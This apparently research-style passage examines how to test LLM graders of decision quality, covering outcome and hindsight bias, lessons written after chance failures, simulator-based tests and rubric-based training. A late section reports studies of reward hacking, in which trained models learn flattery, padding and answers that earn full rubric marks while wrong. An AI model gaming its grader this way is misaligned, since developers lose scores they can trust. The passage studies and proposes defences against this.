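Yu measures the judge against the return of a single flight. The simulator's code, *lunar_lander.py*, varies engine thrust randomly from step to step, so the return includes luck. This matters little for Yu's question, because the judge read about the same flight that the return measures, but a test of decision quality needs action values.

Collecting more comparisons between single flights only shows which action wins more often, which need not be the one with the higher expected value, as with the newsvendor orders of 150 and 225. Yu proves that training on comparisons has this bias when outcomes are random, and demonstrates it in a small bandit where one arm wins 90% of comparisons but has a lower average payoff. None of the 20 policies trained on comparisons settled on the arm with the highest average. *Towards Improving Reward Design in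 RL* (2025) compares distributions of runs instead of single runs.

The judges also read about results rather than reasons. Recognising that a crash is worse than a landing takes much less skill than recognising, before the landing, that a plan to brake late is risky. By the time flights reached a checkpoint, they had usually drifted into different positions, so a difference in return could come from earlier actions as well as later ones.

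A test of decision graders can use the same simulator but give the judge something different to read. The researcher would pause a flight and have several agents each choose a manoeuvre from that point and write down their reasons. Each manoeuvre should last longer than one step, because the simulator runs at 50 steps a second and firing an engine for one step will rarely change the expected return much. A more useful comparison would be between braking at once and drifting towards the pad first.

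To estimate the value of each manoeuvre, the researcher would replay the flight up to the pause, carry out the manoeuvre, and let a fixed reference policy finish the landing, using new random numbers each time. If returns from that position have a standard deviation of 50 points, a difference of 25 points between two manoeuvres reaches twice its standard error after 32 flights per manoeuvre. A difference of 5 points needs 800 flights per manoeuvre, so it makes sense to use most of the simulated flights on pairs whose values are neither obviously different nor nearly tied.

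The grader would see the position, the full payoff rule and the reasoning traces, but nothing that happened after the pause. It would rank the traces on each criterion twice, seeing them in a different order each time, with ties allowed, and score them separately. The scores are necessary because a ranking always puts some trace at the top, even if every plan ends in a crash. They also need their own calibration. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that comparing papers had an advantage because of where it placed the scores, rather than because it ordered the papers better, and that recalibration removed this advantage.

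## Decisions with assigned lucky and unlucky outcomes

In the lander test just proposed, the grader sees nothing that happens after the pause. Graders of AI agents often read the whole record of a run, including how it ended, as the grader in MyPCBench does. An outcome-swap test measures whether the ending affects their marks. The evaluator makes two copies of a record with the same information, reasoning and action, adds a good outcome to one and a bad outcome to the other, and has the grader mark each copy separately. The action value is identical in both, so this difference should be zero:

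outcome bias = average score with the good outcome − average score with the bad outcome.

A simulator makes the test easy because the evaluator can choose the random draw.

Comparing scores with expected value cannot replace this test. Good decisions succeed more often than bad ones, so outcome bias can raise a poor grader's agreement with expected value. Suppose a good decision succeeds 85% of the time and a bad one 60%, and a grader that cannot tell them apart gives 7 after any success and 5 after any failure. It ranks a pair correctly when the good decision succeeds and the bad one fails (0.85 × 0.40 = 34% of the time) and wrongly when the good one fails and the bad one succeeds (0.15 × 0.60 = 9%). The rest are ties. Counting ties as half, its pairwise accuracy is 62.5%, compared with 50% if the outcomes were hidden.

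The same bias makes a good grader less accurate. If a grader scores the good decision 7 and the bad one 6, then adds a point for success and subtracts one for failure, its accuracy drops from 100% to 91%.

### Outcome bias in people

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's decision to perform the bypass averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, the difference was 0.70. Each student rated both versions, and many remembered their first rating and repeated it, which probably made the difference smaller.

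Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. The gap was larger when the physician made the decision (1.81 versus 0.45) than when the patient did (1.76 versus 0.90). No participant rated the decision without seeing an outcome, so the study cannot show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them. A test of graders should therefore include a third copy of each record that stops before the outcome.

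Some of this gap may come from how people understood the question. Most participants in the replication thought the outcome should count, so they may not have been trying to ignore it. But the 44 who thought it should not count still gave average ratings of 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure. Seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked also said outcomes should not matter, and their ratings shifted too.

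Another possible explanation is that people suspect the physician knew something they did not. Baron and Hershey addressed this with gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Subjects rated his decision on a scale from −30 to 30. When he gambled, their ratings averaged 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, their ratings averaged 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if they learned that it would have won. An evaluator should therefore also hide what the rejected actions would have earned, which a simulator can easily report.

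In the last experiment, the outcome conflicted with the quality of the decision. Subjects read about a student who drew cards on behalf of both of them, and each of them won $20 for a red card. In one version, the student first drew from a deck with an unknown mix of colours, then switched to an ordinary deck that was half red. A black card is evidence that the unknown deck has fewer red cards, so switching makes sense after a black card but not after a red one. Subjects still preferred the lucky student. After two wins, 13 subjects became more willing to let the student decide again and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

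### Evidence on language models

No published study appears to have run an outcome swap on a rubric grader. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests 12 judge biases, including length and position, but not outcome bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) uses a catalogue whose closest entry is "fallacy oversight", where a judge overlooks errors in the reasoning and considers only whether the final result is correct. This fault is related to outcome bias, but a correct answer to a maths problem deserves at least some credit, unlike a lucky draw.

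One study gave a language model a version of the physician's case. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans and had GPT-4.1-mini answer as each of them, based on their other responses. The people rated the decision to operate higher when the operation succeeded than when it failed, even though the successful operation was the riskier one. The simulated people approved of the decision in both versions, and their ratings did not differ significantly.

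This is weak evidence that models lack outcome bias. GPT-4.1-mini was imitating people rather than grading, and the higher risk in the successful version could have cancelled out a preference for success. The model may also have been unusually favourable to medicine, since in another question 4% of the simulated people refused a vaccine that about 45% of the real people refused.

More evidence exists on hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable after learning that it happened. This bias could lower the information mark a grader gives, because the grader may believe the agent should have foreseen the failure. *Lessons from Luck* cites two studies that found such effects in language models. Almeida and colleagues (2024) found that hindsight affected models' judgements of legal responsibility much more than people's. Matsuura and colleagues (2026) found that models'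 judgements shifted when the models saw a patient's complete timeline.

Newer models showed little sign of hindsight bias when told to ignore the outcome. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. The models estimated the probability of an outcome before learning what happened. In separate calls, they learned that it had happened and estimated what they would have predicted "from the situation alone". GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave slightly lower probabilities in hindsight, the reverse of the usual bias. Removing the instruction to ignore the outcome raised Sonnet's estimates by 3.9 points and Gemini's, at its high reasoning setting, by 0.9 points. The situations are public, so the models may have seen them in training. A grader could also estimate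 the odds correctly and still mark an unlucky decision down.

### Lessons written after bad luck

Kazuki Nakayashiki's *Lessons from Luck* (October 2026) applies the outcome swap to advice instead of scores. Some agents write lessons from past runs and read them before the next run. Nakayashiki tested whether a lesson written after bad luck would make an agent abandon a good decision.

The study used 256 invented tasks, or "worlds", such as exporting a night's sales records. In each, an agent chose between two tools that cost the same but differed in reliability. A log showed each tool's record over 180 to 365 runs. In one sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs (84.2%) and the worse one in 145 (60.4%). A scripted agent had used one of the tools in the previous run, and Nakayashiki assigned the result, either a success or a temporary error. An error was very weak evidence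 against the better tool, since one more failure would lower its success rate to 83.8% (202 of 241).

Each of 11 models read the scripted run and wrote a lesson. The instructions came from ReasoningBank, a published agent-memory method with one prompt for successes and another for failures. A new session of the same model then read the log, the previous result and one note, and named the tool it would try first in the next run.

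After a chance failure of the better tool, models that read a lesson written from that failure chose the worse tool in 11.6% of runs. The rate was 0.4% both when they instead read an irrelevant fact and when they read a lesson written from a success. The lesson mattered only in combination with the reported failure, since models that read the same lesson after a success chose the worse tool in 0.2% of runs. At the reliabilities in the sample task, a rate of 11.6% would mean about 2.8 fewer successes per hundred runs.

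A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no such effect. Models chose that tool again in 0.4% of runs with the lesson and 0.3% of runs with the irrelevant fact.

Some switches away from the better tool may have been reasonable. In half of the tasks, agents could read in the log that failures were independent one-off events. The effect was 4.2 percentage points in those tasks and 18.1 points in the others, where an agent without this information could reasonably suspect that a tool that had just failed was still broken. The 4.2 points are therefore the better estimate of outright error.

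The models also differed widely. The table shows how often each one chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one.

| Model | Lesson | Lesson with decision-quality note | Lesson from one neutral prompt | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
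| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The decision-quality note added three sentences to the lesson-writing prompt, with instructions to judge the decision on the information available beforehand, not to treat a single outcome as proof that the decision was sound or unsound, and to recommend a change only if the decision had been unsound. The note lowered the average to 7.5%. It eliminated the effect in Gemini 3.8 Flash but reduced it only slightly in Kimi K3 and not at all in Mistral Large 4.

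The average fell to 3.1% with a single neutral prompt for both outcomes, which also invited the model to say if nothing needed to change. ReasoningBank's failure prompt tells the model to explain why the run failed and how to prevent it, which implies there was something to fix. That may explain part of the effect, although the neutral prompt changed two things at once. Grading failed runs with a special "what went wrong?" prompt could introduce the same problem.

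### From lessons to rubric scores

A lesson can lead to a bad choice even if its writer judged the original decision correctly. After one failure, Qwen 3.8 Max advised trying the other backup tool in the same run, which can be sensible. The next session applied this advice to its first choice, although the log showed 309 successes in 365 runs for the better tool and 196 for the other. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, described a failure in one lesson as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Nakayashiki measured how the lessons affected later choices and did not ask for ratings of the decisions, so the 11.6% figure does not estimate outcome bias in graders.

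The materials are public, however, and would suit a direct test. They include four scripted runs per task, which make 512 pairs that differ only in the outcome. A rubric grader could mark every run on frame, alternatives, information and reasoning, and each mark should be the same for both runs in a pair. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a similar test in which people rated ten decisions, then rated them again a week later with different outcomes. A model that keeps no memory between calls could rate both versions on the same day.

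In the scripts, the agent gives a reason only when it picks the better tool, so a grader could separate good decisions from bad ones just by checking for a reason. To prevent this, the scripts need to include an equally fluent but unsound reason for each bad decision.

### Hiding the outcome or asking the grader to ignore it

Hiding the outcome is the most reliable remedy, since a result that is left out of the record cannot influence the grader. This takes more work in a run with many decisions, because the result of one decision is information for the next. In Deb and Krishnan's import business, for example, week 5's sales are partly an outcome of earlier orders, but the agent needs them to place week 6's order. The evaluator therefore has to grade each decision in a separate call, with the record cut off at the time of that decision.

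Outcomes can also leak through search results or training data. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which describes a system that predicts events using web searches, estimates that about 1.65% of search results revealed later information, and concludes that this did not materially affect the system's measured performance. A grader that judges real historical decisions may have learned their outcomes in training, a problem that *HindsightBench* (2026) audits. New random draws in a simulator avoid both kinds of leak if the grader cannot access the run's later files.

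Telling a grader to ignore an outcome is different from preventing it from seeing one, a distinction that Jhang credits to *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026). Instructions seem to help some models and not others, as the decision-quality note did. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) told models to decide refund and insurance requests by applying written criteria to the facts. On close calls, changing the recorded decisions on three very similar past cases from "deny" to "approve" still raised approvals by about 30 to 55 points. This suggests caution about relying on instructions, because telling the models what to base their judgements on did not stop other material in the prompt from changing those judgements. It is not outcome bias,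 though, since past decisions can be proper guidance in a way that luck cannot.

Stating the odds helps against hindsight bias, because a grader that knows the true probability has no reason to infer from a failure that the risk must have been high. The grader can still react directly to the outcome, as Baron and Hershey's subjects showed outcome bias even though they knew the odds. An evaluator should therefore hide the outcome as well as state the odds, which the grader needs to judge the decision.

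### Rubrics written from later events

Some evaluators deliberately show a grader later events. Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, did this with hospital records, where nobody can compute the expected value of a treatment. They split each patient's stay at a random point. For each case, a model that could see the whole record wrote a question, a reference answer and a rubric. A clinician should be able to answer the question from the first part of the stay, while at least one later event supported the reference answer. In a separate call, a model then graded answers from models that had seen only the first part.

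Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for unsafe behaviour. The score is

score = points for all criteria that apply / total positive points available,

limited to the range from 0 to 1. With criteria worth 10, 6 and −8, an answer that satisfies the first but also makes the unsafe recommendation gets (10 − 8) / 16 = 0.125.

The later record helps because it can reveal what was wrong with the patient all along, and it ties the rubric to what a care team did instead of what sounds plausible. Nagar and colleagues used the scores to train an 8-billion-parameter model, which reached 84.9% on new patients, compared with 77.8% for GPT-5.

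A rubric based on later events can require foresight. Suppose a physician starts a broad antibiotic at noon, a laboratory identifies a resistant infection that evening, and the team changes the drug. A rubric written from the whole record might give points for choosing the second drug at noon. Nagar and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring the *question* to be answerable from the earlier record, but a criterion can still depend on information that nobody had at the time of the decision.

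They also selected cases by outcome, excluding patients who died or returned to hospital within two years so that the later record would show successful care. Suppose the bypass operation killed 40% of patients instead of 8%. Patients who had it would then live an average of 0.6 × 15 = 9 years, one fewer than without it. Records of survivors alone would still show 15 years after surgery, and a rubric based on them could reward a decision that shortens life on average. Four physicians helped validate the method, but checking the remaining cases cannot correct for the excluded ones.

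A simulator could show how much seeing the outcome affects the rubrics. One model would write rubrics from complete runs and another from runs cut off at the decision, and the evaluator would compare the scores from each set with exact regret. A third set of rubrics, written only from runs that ended well, would show the effect of leaving out the failures.

### When an outcome is evidence about the decision

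Baron and Hershey separate information that only the decision maker had, information that only the judge has, and information that both share. An outcome can help the judge guess at the first kind. Suppose half of a group of agents use a tool that succeeds 85% of the time and the other half use one that succeeds 60% of the time. An evaluator who sees only that one agent's run failed should lower the chance that it used the better tool from 50% to

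0.15 / (0.15 + 0.40) = 27%.

Once the evaluator can see the log and the agent's choice, the failure adds nothing about the quality of that choice.

Outcomes are also evidence about uncertain probabilities, and this evidence should affect the next decision. A failure hardly changes the estimate for a tool with 240 recorded runs, but it greatly changes the estimate for one with no history, like the unknown arm in the two-round bandit. Neither failure makes the earlier choice worse. Similarly, a newsvendor who is learning the demand distribution should use today's sales to plan tomorrow's order, even though a worse order sometimes earns more on the day.

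Repeated failures can also show that the reference values are wrong. If a tool has a stated success rate of 85%, ten failures in a row would happen by chance about six times in a billion, so after such a run it would be far more sensible to doubt the stated rate than to blame chance.

An instruction to disregard outcomes could therefore go too far. All the errors in *Lessons from Luck* were temporary, and Nakayashiki notes that nobody has tested whether the same remedies would stop agents from learning that a tool has really broken. A test of graders should include such cases. If the better tool fails with a permanent shutdown error, the earlier choice to use it should keep its mark, but an agent that picks it again in the next run should lose marks for information.

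## What agreement in a simulator says about the rubric elsewhere

Suppose a rubric grader orders 95% of pairs correctly in inventory, bandit and poker problems. A company now wants to use it on an agent's plan for entering a new market, where nobody can compute what each plan is worth. The 95% is a reason to trust those marks only if several premises hold:

1. The grader's scores track expected value where someone can compute it.
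2. They do so because the grader applies the criteria to the reasoning, not because it solves the problem itself or rewards a certain style.
3. The same ability works on decisions whose values nobody can compute.
4. The agreement survives when developers train agents to raise the score.

An evaluator who only compares finished agents doesn't need the last premise, but a developer who uses the score as a training reward needs all four. If each premise had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be about 41%.

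### Expected value depends on attitudes to risk

There is little evidence so far for the first premise, and in poker one model's reasoning score doubled while its play probably got worse. More tests in simulators could provide the missing evidence. A harder objection is that expected value may be the wrong standard, because it assumes a utility function, a rule for how much better one result is than another.

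Consider someone with savings of 1,000 who can accept a gamble with equal chances of winning 1,000 and losing 600. The average gain is 200, so a risk-neutral agent, who values every unit of money equally, should accept. A risk-averse agent might instead have a utility equal to the logarithm of its wealth. For this agent, accepting gives

0.5 × ln 2,000 + 0.5 × ln 400 = ln 894.

To the agent, taking the gamble is worth the same as having 894 for certain. It already has 1,000, so it should decline. If it had savings of 10,000, it should accept, because the gamble would then be worth the same as having 10,169 for certain.

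The evaluator can answer this objection by stating the utility function in the task and computing Q as expected utility. In money terms, regret is then 200 if the risk-neutral agent declines and 106 if the risk-averse agent accepts. The grader should also give a lower reasoning mark to a trace that reads "the average gain is 200, so accept" when the evaluator changes only the stated attitude to risk, from neutral to averse.

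Many real decisions depend on what the decision maker wants, but in a simulator that is specified in advance. Agreement with expected value therefore can't show whether a grader would notice that an agent had misjudged what its employer cares about.

### Solving the problem or applying the criteria

A grader can reasonably mark newsvendor answers by calculating the best order, just as a good teacher solves an exercise before marking it. But the market-entry plan has no best order to calculate, so the grader can't use the method that produced the 95% agreement. It has to judge the plan by something the simulator never tested, perhaps length or a confident tone.

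An evaluator can separate the two abilities by using traces that pair both sound and unsound reasoning with both good and bad orders, as in the newsvendor test. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) did something similar for mathematics in *Correct Is Not Enough*. They took sound solutions to school maths problems and had a model insert seven kinds of flaw, such as a wrong operation, a dropped case or filler. They then trained a grader that reads the problem and the reasoning but not the answer key. On problems it had not seen, the grader ranked the sound version above the flawed one in 99% of pairs. It did equally well when the flaw was filler, although those traces averaged 235 words and the sound ones 50, so it was not simply favouring longer traces.

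This is good evidence that a model can learn to recognise flawed reasoning, at least when the flaws resemble those in its training data. But the model might be solving the problems itself, since models can often do school maths.

### Why a failure usually tells more than a success

Suppose half of all candidate graders really apply the criteria. They pass an easy newsvendor test 95% of the time. The others pass it 60% of the time, because many of them can calculate the best order. The chance that a given grader applies the criteria is then

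after a pass: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 61%

after a failure: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) = 11%.

A pass moves the estimate up by 11 points and a failure moves it down by 39. The probabilities are invented, but the asymmetry is typical of simple tests. The task states the goal and all the numbers, so a grader that applies the criteria should pass easily, but a grader can also pass in several other ways. Crossed traces are worth the effort because they rule out most of those ways. If only 10% of graders that don't apply the criteria passed them, a pass would raise the estimate to 90%.

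A failure is informative only if graders that apply the criteria rarely fail. If they too passed just 60% of the time, the estimate would stay at 50% whether a grader passed or failed. Such graders can fail for other reasons. In the lander study, the judges disagreed with the reward partly because their instructions left out a rule about the engines. A grader can fail a chess test because it misreads the board, but assessing a market-entry plan doesn't require reading a chessboard. A grader that gives two decisions the same score may still be able to identify the better one. An evaluator should rule out such causes before rejecting a grader.

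### Decisions without computable values

A grader's agreement with expected value on newspaper orders doesn't guarantee that it will agree on market entry. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) cites large comparisons in which the reliability of model judges varied substantially with the judge, the dataset and the property being judged. A grader's success in one simulator is weak evidence of how it will perform even in another simulator.

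Still, part of the third premise can be tested. The evaluator can use inventory problems to choose the grader and the rubric's wording, freeze both, and then measure accuracy on poker hands and paid tests. The criterion that rewarded gathering more information would probably have failed this check. A grader whose accuracy drops sharply from one simulator to another will probably lose even more accuracy outside simulators.

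Another test hides the numbers from the grader but not from the evaluator. Take the newsvendor with a price of 12 and demand anywhere from 0 to 300, and tell the agent and the grader only that stock costs "well under half the selling price". Behind the phrase, the evaluator draws a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. Expected profit falls in proportion to the cost, so only the average of 2.5 matters:

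expected profit = 12 × (q − q²/600) − 2.5q = 9.5q − q²/50.

The best order is 237.5, and the regret of every other order can still be calculated exactly. The evaluator could make the price and the demand vague in the same way and record how the grader's accuracy falls. A grader whose accuracy drops to chance once the figures are gone is little use for judging a market-entry plan. One that stays accurate has passed a test much closer to its real job, although the test still has a single agreed goal.

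### Which criteria a simulator can test

Simulators can test the reasoning and information criteria directly, because misusing a probability or running a needless test usually raises regret, which can be compared with the grader's marks. They usually can't test the frame and alternatives criteria this way, because the task description states the goal and lists the legal actions. For example, a poker agent whose prompt offers fold, check and raise doesn't have to identify its own options.

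A correlation between frame marks and expected value in such a problem is suspicious. The most likely explanation is a halo effect, where the grader forms one overall impression and applies it to all the criteria.

A problem can test these criteria only if it has a misleading description or an option that the agent has to discover. Suppose a shop manager writes, "We keep selling out by the afternoon. How many should we order so that this stops?" Each unit sells for 12 and costs 3, and demand is uniform from 0 to 300. According to a company document in the agent's folder, the shop's goal is profit. Under the supplier's terms, which are in another file, the shop can buy extra units at 5 each during the day, once it knows how many customers want one.

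With this option, the shop can serve every customer, so revenue averages 12 × 150 = 1,800. The cost is 3 for each of the q units ordered in the morning and 5 for each unit bought later:

expected profit = 1,800 − 3q − 5 × (300 − q)²/600.

The best morning order falls from 225 to 120.

| What the agent does | Expected profit | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the manager's framing and orders 300 | 900 | 270 |
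| Aims for profit, misses the later purchase, orders 225 | 1,012.5 | 157.5 |
| Finds the later purchase but still orders 225 | 1,078.1 | 91.9 |
| Finds the later purchase and orders 120 | 1,170 | 0 |

Each step down the table corrects one fault, first in the frame, then in the alternatives, then in the reasoning. A grader that applies the rubric should raise the matching mark at each step and leave the others roughly unchanged. The grader should read the same files as the agent but should not see the profits.

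The test also needs versions where the manager asks the right question but the supplier's terms contain nothing useful. Otherwise a grader could do well by rewarding every agent that challenges its instructions. If half of the problems contain the option, opening the supplier's file is worth an average of 0.5 × 157.5 = 78.75 to an agent that would otherwise order 225. An agent that opens the file and finds nothing useful has therefore still decided well.

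However, someone had to plant the option, so success would show only that a grader can identify an alternative that is present in the materials. A simulator of this kind cannot test whether the grader would identify a way into the Quebec market that nobody has written down.

### Measuring consistency without an answer key

Where nobody knows the right choice, an evaluator can still ask whether an agent's choices fit together. Helzner measures how closely they follow subjective expected utility, which averages the agent's own utilities using its own probabilities. The model assigns each option r a probability of being chosen:

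P(choose r) = exp(α × V(r)) / (sum of exp(α × V(j)) over all available options j)

where V(r) is the subjective expected utility of option r, on a scale where the worst consequence has a utility of 0 and the best has 1. This is a softmax formula, and α, which cannot be negative, is the agent's sensitivity. At α = 0 the agent picks at random. As α grows, it picks the option with the highest V more and more reliably. If two options have values of 0.6 and 0.5, the agent picks the better one 50% of the time at α = 0, 73% at α = 10 and 99% at α = 50.

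Helzner applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models. The models chose among insurance claims to investigate and among gambles on urns, making 300 choices at each of five temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words). On the gambles, GPT-4o's estimated α fell from 110 at the lowest temperature to 52 at the highest. At those values, GPT-4o would choose the better of two gambles that differ in value by 0.01 75% of the time at the lowest temperature and 63% at the highest. Its α declined similarly on the insurance task. Claude showed no clear trend in either task, but the insurance study could not have reliably detected a decline as steep as GPT-4o's, so this is not evidence that the two models differ.

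The choices could not show what the models believed or wanted. If the worst consequence has a utility of 0, an option that gives a middling consequence with probability p, and otherwise the worst one, has a value of p times the middling consequence's utility. An agent that believes p is 0.8 and puts the utility at 0.5 gets 0.4, and an agent with the two numbers swapped gets the same value and makes the same choices. Gambles with stated odds should in principle separate utilities from beliefs, but in Helzner's simulations, replacing 25 of 50 choices with such gambles narrowed the uncertainty about utilities by less than 1%. In the experiments with language models, no amount of data would have recovered the beliefs, because the design had at most 29 independent comparisons for 64 or more unknowns.

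A low α also doesn't prove that an agent decides carelessly, because the agent may follow a different rule or its preferences may change during the session. Helzner distinguishes three claims, and his results support only the first two: that the model fits the choices, that α differs between conditions of the same study, and that a given α establishes some absolute level of rationality.

A high α doesn't prove that an agent decides well, either. At the original newsvendor prices, a seller who is convinced that 300 customers come every day will order 300 with perfect consistency and earn 112.5 a day less than with the best order. Consistency therefore complements expected value and is useful where expected value is unavailable. A rubric grader could mark GPT-4o's reasons at both ends of the temperature range to see whether the marks fall along with α. Since α doesn't measure the accuracy of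 beliefs, this would check the total or the reasoning mark, but not the information mark.

### When agents train on the score

In reinforcement learning with a rubric, an agent writes several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. One objection to the fourth premise is that agents will learn to produce whatever the grader credits by mistake. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length among the known tricks.

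Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how fast a model learns to exploit its grader. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger models check the grader's marks. When GPT-4o-mini graded the medical questions, the share of newly satisfied criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% by the end of training. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

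About a third of the wrongly credited criteria had several parts, and the answer met only some of them. The reworded information criterion could be wrongly credited in the same way, because it asks the grader to weigh a benefit against a cost, count ordinary actions and exclude useless observations. Splitting it into several separate lines would be safer.

The problem persisted even with a better grader. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The rubrics mostly listed things an answer should contain, so the model learned to write answers that were more complete but less accurate and less concise. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on medical questions, then added precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, to the reward.

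| Qwen2.5-7B | Rubric coverage | Precision | Relative length | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1 | – |
| Trained on coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% |
| Trained on coverage and precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% |

Adding one general criterion for necessity and one for correctness to the rubric barely helped, and judges preferred the resulting model to the original 4.3% of the time. The reward that worked counted each unnecessary or incorrect sentence. In a decision-quality rubric, "considered several alternatives" and "gathered relevant information" also check for what is present. An agent trained on them would probably list more options and buy more tests, whether or not doing so improved its choice.

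#### Scores that give no training signal

A grader can also fail by being too generous. A common training method compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer gets the same score, even a high one, every difference from the average is zero, so the scores don't push training in any direction.

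Han and colleagues had this problem when they replaced their trained grader with an ordinary model and a written rubric. The replacement gave 573 of 600 traces the top mark. If the other 27 marks fell at random, 69% of groups of eight would consist entirely of top marks. Zhang and colleagues count such groups separately from tied pairs, because a group with six equal scores and two lower ones still gives some training signal. They also found that a judge's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness in training. When one judge scored criteria from 0 to 10 instead of true or false, its verdicts were less accurate in all four settings, but the agents trained on them did better in seven of eight comparisons, probably because fewer scores tied.

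A grader can also rank reasoning accurately without improving the model trained on its scores. On programming tasks, Han and colleagues rewarded a model for passing tests and added their trained grader's score for its reasoning. The model solved 51.6% of the problems, against 52.3% with the test reward alone. The difference is nine problems out of 1,228 and could be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. The model solved 54.9% when they multiplied the grader's score by how much the reasoning trace raised the success rate of a second, fixed model that had to write the program.

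The same measure would work for decisions. An evaluator could remove the order from a newsvendor trace, give the remaining text to a fixed model that places its own order, and calculate how much that text reduces the model's regret.

#### Checking the score during training

Testing the grader once, before training, is not enough. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), an independent judge's score rose, peaked and then fell while the training judge's score kept rising. On one set of medical questions, the gap between them grew from 29% to as much as 44%. A constant bias in the training judge would have produced a constant gap, so the agent must have been finding new grading mistakes to exploit.

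The best reply to the objection is to look for those mistakes first. *PReMISE* (2026) notes that consistent scores and agreement with human preferences on ordinary answers do not show whether an answer can score highly while failing on what the rubric is meant to measure. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test this in *Rubric Armor*. One model writes a bad answer that gets full marks, and another repairs the rubric. For example, a rubric that asked only for the capital of France gave full marks to an answer that named Paris but put it in Asia. Agents trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

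All of these studies rely on other models to judge which answers are actually better. A simulator would remove that weakness. The attacking model could write traces that earn full marks for an order of 150, and the regret formula would show that the order is bad. During training, the developer could compute regret at regular intervals and stop when it no longer falls, regardless of the rubric score. Nobody appears to have done this with a decision-quality rubric, and the method would detect only the exploits that agents learn in the simulator.

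### What human experts add

Experts can judge whether the agent understood the real problem, whether it missed an option that a practitioner would think of, and whether its aims were sensible, all of which a simulator fixes in advance. For the market-entry plan, expert judgment may be the only check available.

Experts' agreement with a model grader can mean different things depending on what the experts were asked to do. *Agent-ValueBench* told its psychologists to apply the rubric exactly as written, so their close agreement with the model shows that it applied the rubric as they did, but can't show that the criteria were the right ones. When they disagreed, the model had most often given full credit for a criterion that the psychologists thought was only partly met.

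Another part of that study comes closer. Six psychologists who had seen neither the labels nor the rubric read records written to favour one of two conflicting values, and said which value each record favoured. Their majority judgement was correct for 95% of the records. An evaluator could likewise have experts rank pairs of decisions before they see any rubric, then compare their rankings with the grader's.

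Agreement can also rise without a gain in accuracy. Suppose an expert and a grader each misjudge 20% of pairs. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs. If they make the same errors, they agree on every pair. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) similarly notes that clustered errors can inflate reliability statistics. It recommends reporting how often a judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects each rubric line, measured against trusted labels.

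Simulators can also test how far to trust the experts. Having experts mark the same newsvendor and poker traces as the grader shows how often each is wrong and how often they are wrong together. If the experts also overrate a balanced order of 150, they provide little independent support for the grader's marks on a market-entry plan. They provide more if they catch such errors, though they may still misjudge markets even when they are right about inventory.
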